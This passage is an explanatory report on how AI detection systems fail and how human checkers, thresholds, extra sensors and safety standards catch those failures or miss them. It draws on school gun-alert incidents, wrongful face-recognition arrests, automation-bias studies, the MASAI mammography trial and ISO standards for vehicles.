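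The students' lawyers also allege that police had a photograph of Allen holding the chips and did not look at it properly before drawing their guns. Len Kamdang, one of the lawyers, says in Kelleher's *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun* that people let AI "substitute for their judgment". That may be too simple, because the officers were relying on a report from a colleague, who was relying on a principal, and they may have had no reason to think that a machine had prompted it. If they did have the photograph, checking it was the last chance to catch the error before the confrontation.

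Omnilert apologised to the students after they sued. It told TMZ that a cancelled alert needs to stay cancelled (*Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*, 2026). It told WMAR-2 News that it sends anything that could be a gun for review because missing a real one is the worst possible outcome. This is a good argument for a low threshold, provided that a false alarm takes only a minute of somebody's time, but the consequences at Kenwood were much more serious. The school system told TMZ that it still uses Omnilert in all its schools.

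### A clarinet in Florida

At Kenwood, the school system's checkers made the right decision, but the principal missed it. Jacobs, in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, describes a different failure at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. Software from ZeroEyes, another gun-detection company, identified a pupil's clarinet as a gun. Analysts at ZeroEyes's own monitoring centre must check the image and confirm an alert before it goes to a school or the police. They wrongly confirmed this one, and the school went into a "code red" lockdown.

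The principal later asked parents to warn their children about pretending to have a weapon, which suggests that the pupil was holding the clarinet like a rifle. A long dark tube held that way has much the same outline as a rifle, so a person looking at the image could make the same mistake as the software.

The analysts' working conditions may add to the problem. ZeroEyes told Undark that the analysts' screens stay blank until the software identifies a gun. They therefore know before they look at a picture that the software has found a gun in it, and they can't see what the pupil was doing in the minutes before, which might have been playing the clarinet. Undark also reports that the whole process, from capturing the image to sending officers, supposedly takes less than five seconds. In the laboratory, people mistook tools for guns far less often when they had more time to answer.

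ZeroEyes has published little about its accuracy, so we can't tell from the clarinet incident how often its analysts fail. They may cancel hundreds of false alarms that nobody outside the company hears about.

### A gun that no camera recorded

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old pupil fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed a 16-year-old student, wounded another and then shot himself. The school was running Omnilert's gun-detection software, which produced no alert. Omnilert told Undark that the gunman had not brandished the weapon in view of any camera running the software. The company has since recommended that schools enable the software on all eligible cameras where feasible.

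A human checker could not have helped, because there was no alert to check. The case also shows why a detection rate measured on pictures of guns can mislead a school. If software detects 90 percent of the guns its cameras can see, and the cameras can see the gun in half of all attacks, it detects the gun in 45 percent of attacks. Even an alert at the first shot would have given the school only 17 seconds. At Kenwood, police took six minutes to arrive after the principal passed on the alert.

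Antonyous Henin, a student grazed by a bullet in the shooting, sued Omnilert and the installer in 2026. According to Futurism, he alleges that Omnilert knew or should have known about serious limits to its system while advertising "unparalleled reliability". Omnilert's chief executive had said after the shooting that the system did not fail to recognise a gun. That seems correct, but it is a weak defence of the product, since someone planning an attack will usually hide the gun until the last moment. Critics of the school system told Undark that a traditional metal detector would probably have found the gun.

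Undark also cites a 2024 paper that found little or no empirical evidence that such systems prevent shootings in real settings. School shootings are rare, so this evidence will be hard to collect even if the systems work.

### Automation bias

People who check a machine's answers tend to accept some that they would have rejected working alone. Psychologists call this automation bias. It can also make people overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

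*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an early experiment in which students monitored gauges during a simulated flying task. Some students had an automated aid that usually announced events requiring a response. When the aid failed to announce an event, they responded only 59 percent of the time, while students without an aid responded correctly to 97 percent of the same events. When the aid recommended something that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

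Professional training doesn't remove the bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and placed each in a standard category for how suspicious it looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

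| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would not notice the danger. Experience helped when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists misclassified more than half of those mammograms.

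Average accuracy can also hide automation bias. If a real system made wrong suggestions 5 percent of the time, the inexperienced radiologists' overall accuracy would be about 77 percent, only three points below their accuracy with a perfect system. Yet they would correct only one in five of its errors. The experiment doesn't show how many patients automation bias harms, because a wrong category doesn't always mean a missed cancer, and 12 errors in 40 is far more than a hospital would tolerate.

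A newer study suggests that teaching people about AI is not enough to keep its errors from misleading them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. All diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For one group, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the group with error-free advice. The study was small and used written cases rather than images.

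People can also trust a machine too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists gave a model's predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement. Whether people trust a machine too much or too little probably depends on how confident they are, how the system presents its answer and what experience they have had with it.

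Someone who checks gun alerts may feel both pressures. The label "gun" makes them more likely to see one, while hundreds of false alarms get them used to pressing "cancel". If one alert in 1,100 were true and 12 arrived each day, a checker would see a real gun about once every three months. Airport screeners and radiologists miss rare targets in this situation. The officials who cancelled the Kenwood alert were right, but a checker who cancelled every alert without looking would also have been right that evening and almost every other evening.

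### Wrongful arrests after face matches

Police use face recognition to identify a face in a photograph or video. The software turns the face into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists for the photographs in a database, and returns the most similar ones. It can return candidates even if the person isn't in the database. If the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, a search of 10 million photographs will return about ten innocent people who all look somewhat like the suspect.

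In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop in 2018. Software had matched a poor still from the shop's video to his old driving-licence photograph. Police then showed six photographs to a security contractor, who picked out Williams. She had seen the thief only in the same video. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody.

The photo line-up failed as an independent check on the software. When software has searched millions of photographs for the face most like the thief's, a witness who then picks that face out of six is partly responding to the same resemblance. A line-up can't distinguish the thief from someone who looks very much like him, so an independent check needs another kind of evidence, such as an alibi, a phone's location or a fingerprint.

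Police have often had ready access to evidence that a face match was wrong. Detroit officers arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, although nobody had described the suspect as pregnant. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after a face match and a photo line-up. He was about eight inches (20 centimetres) taller and 70 pounds (32 kilograms) heavier than the man the victim had described, and his phone's location data put him about 12 miles from the crime. In both cases, comparing the suspect with the description would have taken a few minutes.

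MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer (2025), in the Washington Post's *Arrested by AI*, counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after face matches. They also found 15 police departments that had arrested people identified this way without other evidence connecting them to the crime. Eight is a minimum, because a case becomes public only if someone discovers the software's role and proves the arrest wrong. Nobody knows how many searches police ran over the same period, so the count can't give an error rate. Under a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, Detroit police may not arrest someone based on a face match alone, or on a match followed only by a line-up.

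Many police departments tell officers to treat a match as a lead and to compare the faces themselves. This check is weaker than most people assume, because people are good at recognising faces they know but much worse at matching strangers. In the *Glasgow Face Matching Test* (2010), Burton, White and McNeill asked people whether two clear photographs, taken on the same day with different cameras, showed the same person. On the short version, they were right about 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Even people who match faces for a living make mistakes. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White and colleagues, 2014) found that officers accepted 14 percent of photographs that showed someone other than the person in front of them. Officers with long service did no better than new ones.

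Checking a list of candidates from software is harder still, because the software has already removed everyone who looks clearly different. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, using candidate lists from a real system for screening passport applications. Students made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces, and passport staff who used the system every day did no better.

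These studies are about a decade old, but there is little reason to think that people have become better at matching faces since. Better software may make the task harder, because the innocent people it returns will resemble the suspect more closely. In the 2015 study, however, specialist facial examiners with extensive training were 20 percentage points more accurate than the other two groups.

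## Choosing safeguards to fit the errors

The right safeguard depends on the error. Trained examiners can prevent some wrongful arrests, but checking alerts could not have helped at Antioch High School, where no camera recorded the gun. A manufacturer or a school can change the threshold, add a second checker, have the system refer low-confidence cases to a person, or limit where the system is used.

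### Thresholds based on cost

Suppose a hazard is real with probability p. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × the cost of a miss. Acting is the better choice when

p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The harm of a miss here means the extra harm compared with acting. If braking causes 1 unit of harm whether or not anyone is in the road, and a collision causes 1,000, a miss causes 999 units more than braking. The threshold is then 0.1 percent, as in the earlier braking example.

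A needless emergency stop mainly endangers whoever is driving behind. Suppose one such stop in 500 causes an injury as serious as a pedestrian would suffer if the car failed to detect them. The car should then brake hard when the probability of a pedestrian in its path exceeds about 0.2 percent. If a lorry is following so closely that one stop in 50 would cause such an injury, the threshold rises to about 2 percent. Slowing gently might cause such an injury once in 100,000 times, so the threshold for slowing is about 0.001 percent. The car should therefore slow down, but not make an emergency stop, for an object with a 0.1 percent chance of being a pedestrian.

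Suppose that, in responding to a gun alert, sending armed police to a harmless child counts as 1 unit of harm and failing to send them to a real gun counts as 100. Police should go when the probability of a gun exceeds 1/101, or about 1 percent. Asking a member of staff to look at the picture might count as 0.01 units, so it is worth doing when the probability exceeds 0.01 percent. The table applies both thresholds to the school system in the previous section, where one clip in 10 million shows a gun and the checker cancels 99 percent of false alarms and 5 percent of real ones.

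| Alert | Chance of a real gun | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet checked | 0.09% | ask staff to look |
| Confirmed by the checker | 7.9% | send police |
| Cancelled by the checker | 0.0045% | do nothing |

The second row depends on what police can achieve. If they would usually come too late, as they would have at Antioch, failing to send them might do 10 units of harm instead of 100. The threshold would rise to 9 percent, and even a confirmed alert would fall short of it. A school could also make false alarms less harmful, for example by first sending one officer who has seen the picture. These harm values are judgements about children's safety, so a school board has a better claim to set them than the software's supplier.

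The rule requires a true probability, but a confidence score may not be one, and very low probabilities are hard to check. If 0.2 percent of the objects with a certain score are really pedestrians, an engineer needs nearly 8,000 such objects to estimate that share to within half its value. A threshold also can't accept a real person while rejecting an advertisement with a higher score. Telling them apart takes more information, which a second checker may have.

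### Two checkers with the same blind spots

A second checker helps only with errors that it doesn't share. Suppose two checkers each miss a share p of hazards, and the second one copies the first on a share κ of cases and judges the rest independently. This is the interpretation of κ, or error consistency, that Klein and colleagues gave. Both checkers then miss a hazard with probability

κ × p + (1 − κ) × p² = p² + κp(1 − p)

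| κ | Both miss, if each misses 20% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 0.01% |
| 0.19 | 7.0% | 0.20% |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 0.60% |

The driver and classifier in the earlier example had a κ of 0.19, and two convolutional networks had a κ of about 0.6 on hybrids of the cat-elephant type. Compared with independent errors, a κ of 0.19 less than doubles the shared misses when each checker misses 20 percent, but makes them 20 times as common when each misses 1 percent. A manufacturer that multiplies two small failure rates can therefore badly underestimate the risk that both systems fail, even if they seem to have little in common.

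The second checker also adds false alarms. In the next table, each checker misses 20 percent of hazards and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of harmless scenes, and κ is the same for both kinds of error.

| κ | Act on either alarm: misses | Act on either alarm: false alarms | Act only if both agree: misses | Act only if both agree: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 9.8% | 36.0% | 0.3% |
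| 0.19 | 7.0% | 8.8% | 33.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 6.9% | 26.4% | 3.1% |

Acting on either alarm makes sense when responding is easy and low-risk but missing the hazard would be disastrous. It is a poor rule for sending armed police. If a county with 12 false gun alerts a day added a second detector of the same quality and acted on alerts from either one, it could have up to 24 false alerts a day.

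A classifier can share far fewer errors with a person than with a second classifier, even when the person is the less accurate partner. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared thirteen classifiers with people on 10,000 photographs in ten categories, such as cat, ship and truck. One classifier was right on 85.0 percent of the photographs and one set of human answers on 81.9 percent, and both were wrong on 4.2 percent. The same classifier and a second one that was right on 90.0 percent were both wrong on 7.7 percent. These figures imply a κ of about 0.10 for the person and the classifier and 0.56 for the two classifiers.

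The classifiers' errors were nearly as similar when their training labels or network designs differed. However, some of the difference between the person's errors and the classifiers' may have come from carelessness. A majority vote of three people was right on 91 percent of the photographs, so many of one person's errors were slips that the others didn't repeat. The classifiers had also learned from error-prone human labels. With clean labels, the best models are almost perfect on these photographs, so a human partner would have little to correct.

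### Cameras with radar or lidar

Two models that use the same camera receive images affected by the same lens, glare and fog. Radar sends out radio waves, which pass through fog. It measures distance and relative speed but gives little detail about shape. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark, though fog and smoke scatter its laser beams.

Suppose a camera system misses 1 percent of vehicles in clear weather and 60 percent in dense fog, and fog covers 2 percent of the driving. A radar system misses 5 percent in any weather. Adding the radar to the camera would leave 0.11 percent of vehicles undetected by either. Adding a second camera model as good as the first would leave 0.73 percent undetected, nearly seven times as many, even if the two models erred independently in each kind of weather. The radar is therefore the better addition, although it misses 5 percent of vehicles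 overall and the camera misses only 2.2 percent.

Extra sensors help with errors that come from light. Lidar could show that the man in the bus-shelter advertisement is flat, and it could distinguish a white van from a white wall by distance. Lidar would help much less with errors of interpretation. In Tempe, for example, Uber's system had lidar and detected the woman throughout. Similarly, a car can detect every cone in a row and still not recognise a closed lane. Neither a camera nor lidar can reliably measure the depth of muddy water.

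The software also needs a rule for handling conflicting sensor readings. If the car brakes whenever either sensor indicates an obstacle, it will also brake for the radar's false alarms, such as strong echoes from a metal sign. Requiring both sensors to detect the obstacle would make the radar useless in fog, where the camera can't see. A better rule gives the camera less weight as visibility falls, but that requires the car to measure visibility correctly.

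### When a person and a machine do better together

In the study by Liu and colleagues, the person and the classifier that scored 85.0 percent could together have been right on 95.8 percent of the photographs if somebody had always known which answer to choose. The researchers tried using the person's answer whenever the classifier's confidence was about 0.6 or below, which raised accuracy from 85.0 to 90.1 percent. A majority vote of three people raised it to 93.2 percent, and a second classifier raised it to 87.3 percent. The rule works because people's accuracy hardly depended on the classifier's confidence, so they did fairly well on many photographs for which its confidence was low. The researchers compared thresholds on the test photographs, so the gain on new ones might be slightly smaller.

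Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out when it is worth pairing a person with a network. They showed 145 people distorted photographs from 16 categories and asked them to name the category and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five convolutional networks classified the same 4,800 images. The correlation between the underlying judgements was about 0.4 for a person and a network, and about 0.7 for two people or two networks.

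Let a and b measure how clearly the right category stands out for each member of a pair, relative to the random variation in their judgements, and let ρ be the correlation between them. In simplified form, the strength of the combined judgement is

√((a² + b² − 2abρ) ÷ (1 − ρ²))

Two equally good networks, with a = b = 1 and ρ = 0.7, have a combined strength of 1.08. Replacing one of them with an equally good person, with ρ = 0.4, raises it to 1.20. If the person's strength is only 0.8, the combined strength is 1.09, barely better than two networks. At 0.7 it falls to 1.05, less than two networks. A person can therefore add more than a second network would, even when the machine is more accurate, but not if the gap is large.

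The software combined the two answers more accurately when it had confidence information. On the most distorted photographs, pairs were right 63.6 percent of the time without it. Adding the network's scores raised this to 70.7 percent, and adding the person's ratings raised it to 72.2 percent. Correcting for the categories that each side tended to confuse brought it to 74.8 percent. Asking a gun-alert checker "how sure are you?" would take almost no extra effort.

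Real teams often do worse than this. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in average performance in standard deviations, using Hedges' g. On average, teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

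When people outperformed the AI, the human-AI team did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the team did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study that used the same design and equally accurate AI in both.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
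| Spot fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore advice. People whose accuracy is close to chance, as with the hotel reviews, overrule the machine at the wrong times. A safety official with a clear picture of a bag of crisps can probably tell when to overrule the machine, but an ordinary police officer comparing two strangers' faces may not be able to.

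In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output. Showing people the machine's confidence had no significant effect on the team's results, although similar information had helped the software that Steyvers and colleagues used. Confidence may therefore be more useful when software weighs it than when a person does. The experiments varied enormously, so we can't use the averages to predict how one hospital or one car will do.

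When the AI is better than the person, the person can also improve by following all its advice. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that this raises the question of why the person should be involved at all, apart from legal and ethical reasons. One answer is to give the person a different job.

### Sorting mammograms

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) divided the work in this way. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them would read it. About 90 percent of the mammograms went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That means about 110 readings per 100 mammograms instead of 200, which fits the trial's reported 44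 percent cut in workload.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results for nearly 106,000 women. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. The first row of the table comes from a review by Sánchez (2026), *Augmentation or erosion?*

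| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading would not raise the interval-cancer rate by more than 20 percent. It succeeded, because the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. There were 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without it, but that range includes zero difference. The headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is therefore stronger than the evidence.

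The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been found within two years without it. Some may have been dangerous cancers caught early, and others may never have caused harm. It is somewhat reassuring that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those that had not spread from where they began. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

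Under this arrangement, a radiologist still reads every mammogram, and the software's score is used to choose which ones get a second reading, where it is most useful. The arrangement is weakest when the software gives a cancer a low score, because that mammogram loses its second reader. Automation bias may also make the remaining reader less careful after seeing the low score.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, used the software as a reader. One radiologist and the software found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. The study also tested the software as a third reader alongside two radiologists who could not see its results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that a mammogram with a high enough score went to a consensus meeting even if neither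 radiologist had flagged it. This follows the rule of acting on any alarm, but the meeting can dismiss false alarms before the clinic calls a woman back. Hiding the score from the radiologists also keeps their judgments independent of the software.

### Handing over when unsure

A system that declines to answer and passes the case on is abstaining. Abstention pays when

(1 − p) × cost of an error > cost of handing over

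where p is the probability that the system's answer is right. If an error costs 20 times as much as a handover, the system should hand over whenever p is below 95 percent.

Handing low-scoring cases to a person does not catch errors made with high confidence. Suppose a classifier gets 50 of 1,000 street pictures wrong, 35 of them with scores below 0.6 and 15 with scores above 0.95. If 100 pictures score below 0.6, a person has to check all of them to correct at most 35 errors. Raising the threshold to 0.95 might send the person 400 pictures and still miss the 15 errors scored above it. Two of the models that miscounted animals' legs gave an average confidence of 91 percent, so a handover threshold of 90 percent would have caught few of their mistakes. A detector that misses a pedestrian altogether gives no score for that pedestrian, so no threshold would send the case to a person.

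Good overall calibration does not solve this, because it can hide poor calibration in one kind of weather. Suppose eight out of nine detections with a score of 0.9 come from clear days, when 95 percent are correct, and one in nine comes from fog, when 50 percent are correct. Together, 90 percent are correct, so the detector looks perfectly calibrated even though its score greatly overstates its accuracy in fog. Engineers need to check calibration separately for each condition in which they rely on the scores.

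A system can also use warning signs other than its own confidence, such as low contrast across the image, a conflict between camera and radar, or an object whose category keeps changing. In Tempe, the category started changing early enough for the car to slow down gently. These signs don't appear when the system misreads a clear, stable image, such as the bus-shelter advertisement.

Handing over also requires somebody who can take over in time. At 100 km/h, as in the Tesla example, a driver needs at least 3.5 seconds' warning to stop. A robotaxi can slow down or signal a remote worker for help, but many cars may need help at once. If each of 1,000 cars needs help once every 100 hours, the company averages ten requests an hour. In a power cut, most of the fleet may need help within minutes. Stopping isn't always safe, since a stationary car can block a fire engine.

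### What the standards ask for

Operating limits keep a system away from conditions it handles badly. To set them, engineers have to test each condition separately, because an average can hide a failure. A detector that finds 99.8 percent of pedestrians in clear weather and 60 percent in fog still finds 99 percent overall if fog makes up 2 percent of the test.

The limit can be a lower speed rather than a complete ban. If a detector is reliable only up to 40 metres in fog, a car that takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 4 m/s² on a wet road can stop within that distance from 58 km/h. If the detector is reliable only up to 20 metres, the highest safe speed is 39 km/h. Such a limit works only if the car can detect fog, so weather reports and road sensors are useful independent checks.

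Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) describe how vehicle makers should find and manage such weaknesses. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards in systems that are working as designed. A camera dazzled by low sun isn't broken, so it falls outside ISO 26262, an older standard that covers faults in electrical and electronic systems.

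*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) summarises what ISO 21448 requires at each stage. Low sun on a wet road can serve as an example:

1. The manufacturer identifies the possible harm, such as hitting a stationary car, and sets criteria for how much risk is acceptable.
2. Engineers search for weaknesses and for the triggering conditions that expose them. Here the weakness is a camera that loses the car ahead, and the triggering condition is glare.
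3. If the risk is too high, they improve the system, restrict its use or have it hand control to the driver.
4. They test the known dangerous scenarios.
5. They show that the remaining risk from unknown dangerous scenarios also meets the criteria.

The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse and monitoring after sale. ISO gives a driver's lack of attention as an example of how misunderstanding a system's limits can affect safety. This example is relevant to the Tempe operator and Tesla's customers.

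The second document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies mainly to machine learning. ISO describes a process that starts with safety requirements for the AI and covers the quality and completeness of its data, the design of measures to contain failures, and testing. The manufacturer then has to use the evidence to argue that the system is safe. The contents list also includes designing thresholds, collecting data from vehicles in use, and retraining followed by renewed approval.

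*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) says the older standards were no longer sufficient for the risks of AI. That slightly overstates the shortcomings of ISO 21448, which expressly includes weaknesses in AI algorithms, but ISO/PAS 8800 covers data and training much more fully. It still doesn't detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026. Following these standards is voluntary unless a law or a contract requires it, and a manufacturer can follow every step and still overlook a triggering condition.

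### Testing for conditions nobody has listed

Even known conditions take a lot of testing. To show with 95 percent confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1 percent of pedestrians in fog, engineers need about 300 independent encounters with no misses. Five kinds of weather, four kinds of light and 15 kinds of object make 300 combinations, and testing them all this way would take about 90,000 encounters. Many combinations, such as a wheelchair user in a snowstorm at dusk, are too rare to collect on the road.

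Unknown conditions are harder still, because nobody can draw up a list of them. If a dangerous situation arises once in a million miles, a test fleet that drives a million miles has a 37 percent chance of never meeting it. But engineers can estimate how much they haven't seen. By a rule that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed, the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is roughly

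number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of observations

Suppose a fleet has recorded 50,000 hazards, and 200 of them were the only example of their kind. About one in 250 of the next hazards will then be of a new kind. This estimate assumes that future roads resemble the test roads, so it fails when a company expands to a city with floods or freeway work zones that its cars have rarely encountered. It also doesn't measure how dangerous the new hazards will be.

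Simulation can produce rare situations more cheaply. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes software that turns triggering conditions such as clutter, hidden objects and narrow passages into virtual layouts. If the navigation software breaks a safety limit in one of them, the method records a scenario that was unknown and unsafe. This can reveal dangerous combinations that no engineer thought of, but not conditions that the simulator can't represent, such as the way smoke scatters laser light if nobody has programmed it.

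Some conditions will therefore first appear on public roads. Recording near misses helps the manufacturer correct the software before the next encounter, but it does not protect the people present at the first one. They depend on safeguards that work even when nobody foresaw the error, such as a low speed near places where people walk. Once the brakes take hold, a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in 5 metres from 30 km/h and in 20 metres from 60 km/h.
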